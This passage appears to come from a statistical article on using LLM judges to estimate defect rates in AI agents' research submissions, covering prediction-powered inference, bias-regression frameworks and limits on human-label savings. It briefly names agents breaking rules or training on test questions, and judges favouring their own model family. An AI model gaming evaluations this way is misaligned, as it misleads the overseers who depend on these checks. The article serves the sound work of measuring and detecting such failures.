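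Suppose the judge flags 170 of 1,000 submissions. In a random sample of 200 others, it misses six defective submissions and wrongly flags eight sound ones. The estimate is

170/1,000 + (6 − 8)/200 = 17% − 1% = 16%

The estimate is unbiased for any judge, because the judge's average error appears once in each sum with opposite signs and cancels out. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method doesn't need separate estimates of recall and specificity.

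A very bad judge could make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe a version that prevents this by taking a weighted average of the two estimates. The best weight on the prediction-powered estimate is

λ = Cov(H, J) / [(1 + n/N) Var(J)]

which is about 0.6 in the example. If the judge's verdicts have no relation to the human ones, λ is zero and the evaluator relies on the human labels alone.

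The table shows approximate 95% margins of error for the methods, in percentage points. It assumes that people check a random sample of 200, the true rate is 16%, and the judge has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95.

| Method | Judge grades 1,000 more | Judge grades an unlimited number more |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.1 | ±5.1 |
| Corrected rate | ±5.7 | ±4.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.4 | ±3.8 |
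| Weighted version | ±3.8 | ±3.5 |

With 1,000 judged submissions, the corrected rate is less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone, because the correction uses those labels only to measure the judge's accuracy. The labels come from a random sample of 200 submissions, so they are also direct evidence of how common defects are. Prediction-powered inference uses that evidence.

The corrected rate is more useful when the human-checked cases are not a random sample of the submissions the evaluator wants to count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that it can then stay unbiased when prediction-powered inference doesn't. For example, an evaluator could measure a judge's recall and specificity on a batch in which half the submissions are defective, then use the judge on a batch with few defects. But recall and specificity must be the same in both batches, which is doubtful if the first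 contains planted errors and the second contains an agent's own errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related method that also uses the judge's error rates and can treat groups of cases separately when the judge's accuracy differs between them.

Human checks also have to be made on the same unit as the quantity being estimated. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the standard method fails when people label individual documents but the evaluator's score applies to a whole search query. The same problem would arise if people checked single numbers in a paper but the evaluator wanted to estimate the share of papers that are sound.

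### Finding out where a judge and people differ

Correcting the total doesn't show which submissions the judge treats differently from people. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute for finding these differences. It uses regression to estimate how much each score depends on who graded the work, which model produced it, and other features such as its length.

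In the simplest case, a person and an LLM grader both score the same 100 answers from 1 to 10. The framework treats each score as a range on a continuous hidden scale, and the position φ on that scale is

φ = β₀ + β₁G

where G is +1 for the LLM and −1 for the person. The difference between the two graders is 2β₁. The analysis is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for this difference instead of a single figure. If the whole range is close enough to zero, the evaluator can treat the graders as equivalent. Dubois and colleagues mention a common convention of −0.18 to 0.18 on this scale.

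The evaluator can then add a term for the agent and a term for the combination of grader and agent. For yes-or-no verdicts, the equation becomes

log-odds of a flag = β₀ + β₁G + β₂A + β₃GA

where A is +1 for one agent and −1 for the other. Suppose people flag 30% of each agent's submissions, while the judge flags 30% of the first agent's and 15% of the second's. Overall, the judge looks somewhat lenient. The fitted values are β₁ = −0.22 and β₃ = 0.22, and the gap between the judge and people is 2(β₁ + β₃A). This is zero for the first agent and −0.89 for the second, so all the leniency concerns one agent. A judge that favours work from its own model family could produce this pattern.

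Further terms can show whether particular submissions are hard for every grader, or whether one grader consistently scores certain submissions differently. This matters because repeated grading can reduce random disagreement, but a judge that always passes a certain kind of paper needs different instructions or evidence.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the framework on simulated data, so their examples illustrate the method but don't measure bias in real judges. Because the framework compares the judge with human graders, it can't detect a defect that both overlook. It still lets an evaluator learn more from human reviews that are already paid for.

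### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues worked out the most that any correction of this kind can achieve. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, a judge can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, however many submissions the judge grades. In the running example, ρ² is 0.54 and the limit is 2.2. To estimate the defect rate to within three points, an evaluator would need about 574 human reviews without the judge and at least 266 with it. At $1,000 per review, the judge could save up to $308,000, but people would still have to do hundreds of reviews.

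Their main theorem is that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels. The judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are correct, and the theorem requires it to be at least 50%. The model's accuracy is the share of its work that is correct, which in research grading means the share of an agent's submissions that are sound.

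This condition holds exactly when at least half of the judge's flags are wrong. The judge's correct verdicts are its correct passes plus its correct flags, and the sound submissions are its correct passes plus its wrong flags. Correct passes count toward both totals, so correct verdicts can't outnumber sound submissions unless correct flags outnumber wrong ones.

The limit follows from how much uncertainty remains after the judge has given its verdict. Let k be the share of submissions that the judge flags, π the share of flagged submissions that are defective, and u the share of passed submissions that are defective. The remaining variance is

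kπ(1 − π) + (1 − k)u(1 − u)

Under the theorem's condition, π is at most one half. So is u, since otherwise the judge would be wrong more than half the time overall. Both 1 − π and 1 − u are then at least one half, and the remaining variance is at least

½[kπ + (1 − k)u] = d/2

where d is the share of all submissions that are defective. Before the verdict, the variance was d(1 − d), which is less than d. At least half of it therefore remains, and this share is exactly 1 − ρ².

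The theorem also assumes that verdicts are yes or no, that the human labels are correct and come from a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. Choosing the sample more carefully might help somewhat, but when Dorner and colleagues grouped similar cases before sampling, the saving from the judge still rarely exceeded a factor of two for leading models. Using the judge's confidence instead of a plain verdict helped a little.

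In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the possible saving was usually below a factor of two, even when the judge was stronger than the model it graded. The exception was when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are now old, but the mathematics doesn't depend on their age.

The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply when a judge's verdicts are much more accurate than the agent's work, because the theorem's main condition excludes such judges. A judge of research can have this advantage. With the full transcript and a fresh rerun, it can discover that an agent trained on test questions, even if it couldn't have done the research itself. It may also have evidence that the agent lacks, such as a private test set. Dorner and colleagues had in mind tasks where judging is about as hard as doing the work, and they say that larger savings are possible where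 judging is much easier.

The general limit of 1 / (1 − ρ²) still applies. With 16% of submissions defective, a judge with a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 would make each human label worth up to about eight labels used without the judge. But access to evidence doesn't guarantee savings close to this. Luo and colleagues tested a judge on projects, half of which had a methodological flaw. Based on their figures, the judge's verdicts would have saved almost no human labels when it had only the paper, and would have made each label worth at most 1.3 when it also had the logs and code. Large savings are most plausible for breaches that leave a clear trace in the files, and less likely when the judge has to identify a missing experiment.

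The evaluator also can't measure a judge's bias once and apply the same correction to every agent, because the bias can differ between agents. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can even reverse a ranking. If the judge grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers, a better model loses a point each time it is right and the judge is wrong. Each agent therefore needs its own human-checked sample. At 200 human reviews per agent, comparing nine agents would take 1,800 reviews.

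### From a corrected average to a single submission

Even a perfect correction doesn't identify the defective submissions. In the example with a true rate of 16%, a batch of 1,000 would on average look like this:

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 128 | 42 | 170 |
| Passed | 32 | 798 | 830 |

The correction changes the total from 170 to 160 but doesn't change any individual verdict. The evaluator learns that about 32 of the 830 passes are defective, but not which ones. Any given pass has a 3.9% chance of being defective, and any given flag has a 25% chance of being wrong.

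The corrected total is enough for a report on how often agents break the rules, but a decision that relies on one submission requires a review of that submission. A submission that the judge passed has a 3.9% chance of being defective. If a person who catches 90% of defects independently of the judge also finds nothing wrong, that chance falls to about 0.4%.

Searching the passes for the remaining defects is expensive because a reviewer would have to examine about 26 passes for each defective one, or 29 after allowing for defects the reviewer misses. Having people check everything was therefore worthwhile only if the harm from a missed defect was at least about 29 times the cost of a review.

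An evaluator may instead want to show that defects among the passes are rare. If people review k randomly chosen passes and find nothing wrong, the highest defect rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/k)

To show that fewer than 1% of passes are defective, people need to review about 300 and find no defects. If they catch only half of all defects, 300 clean reviews show only that the rate is below about 2%. Even if reviewers catch every defect, the rate could still be as high as nearly 10% after 30 clean reviews, and 78% after two, the most that Kirgis and colleagues could arrange.
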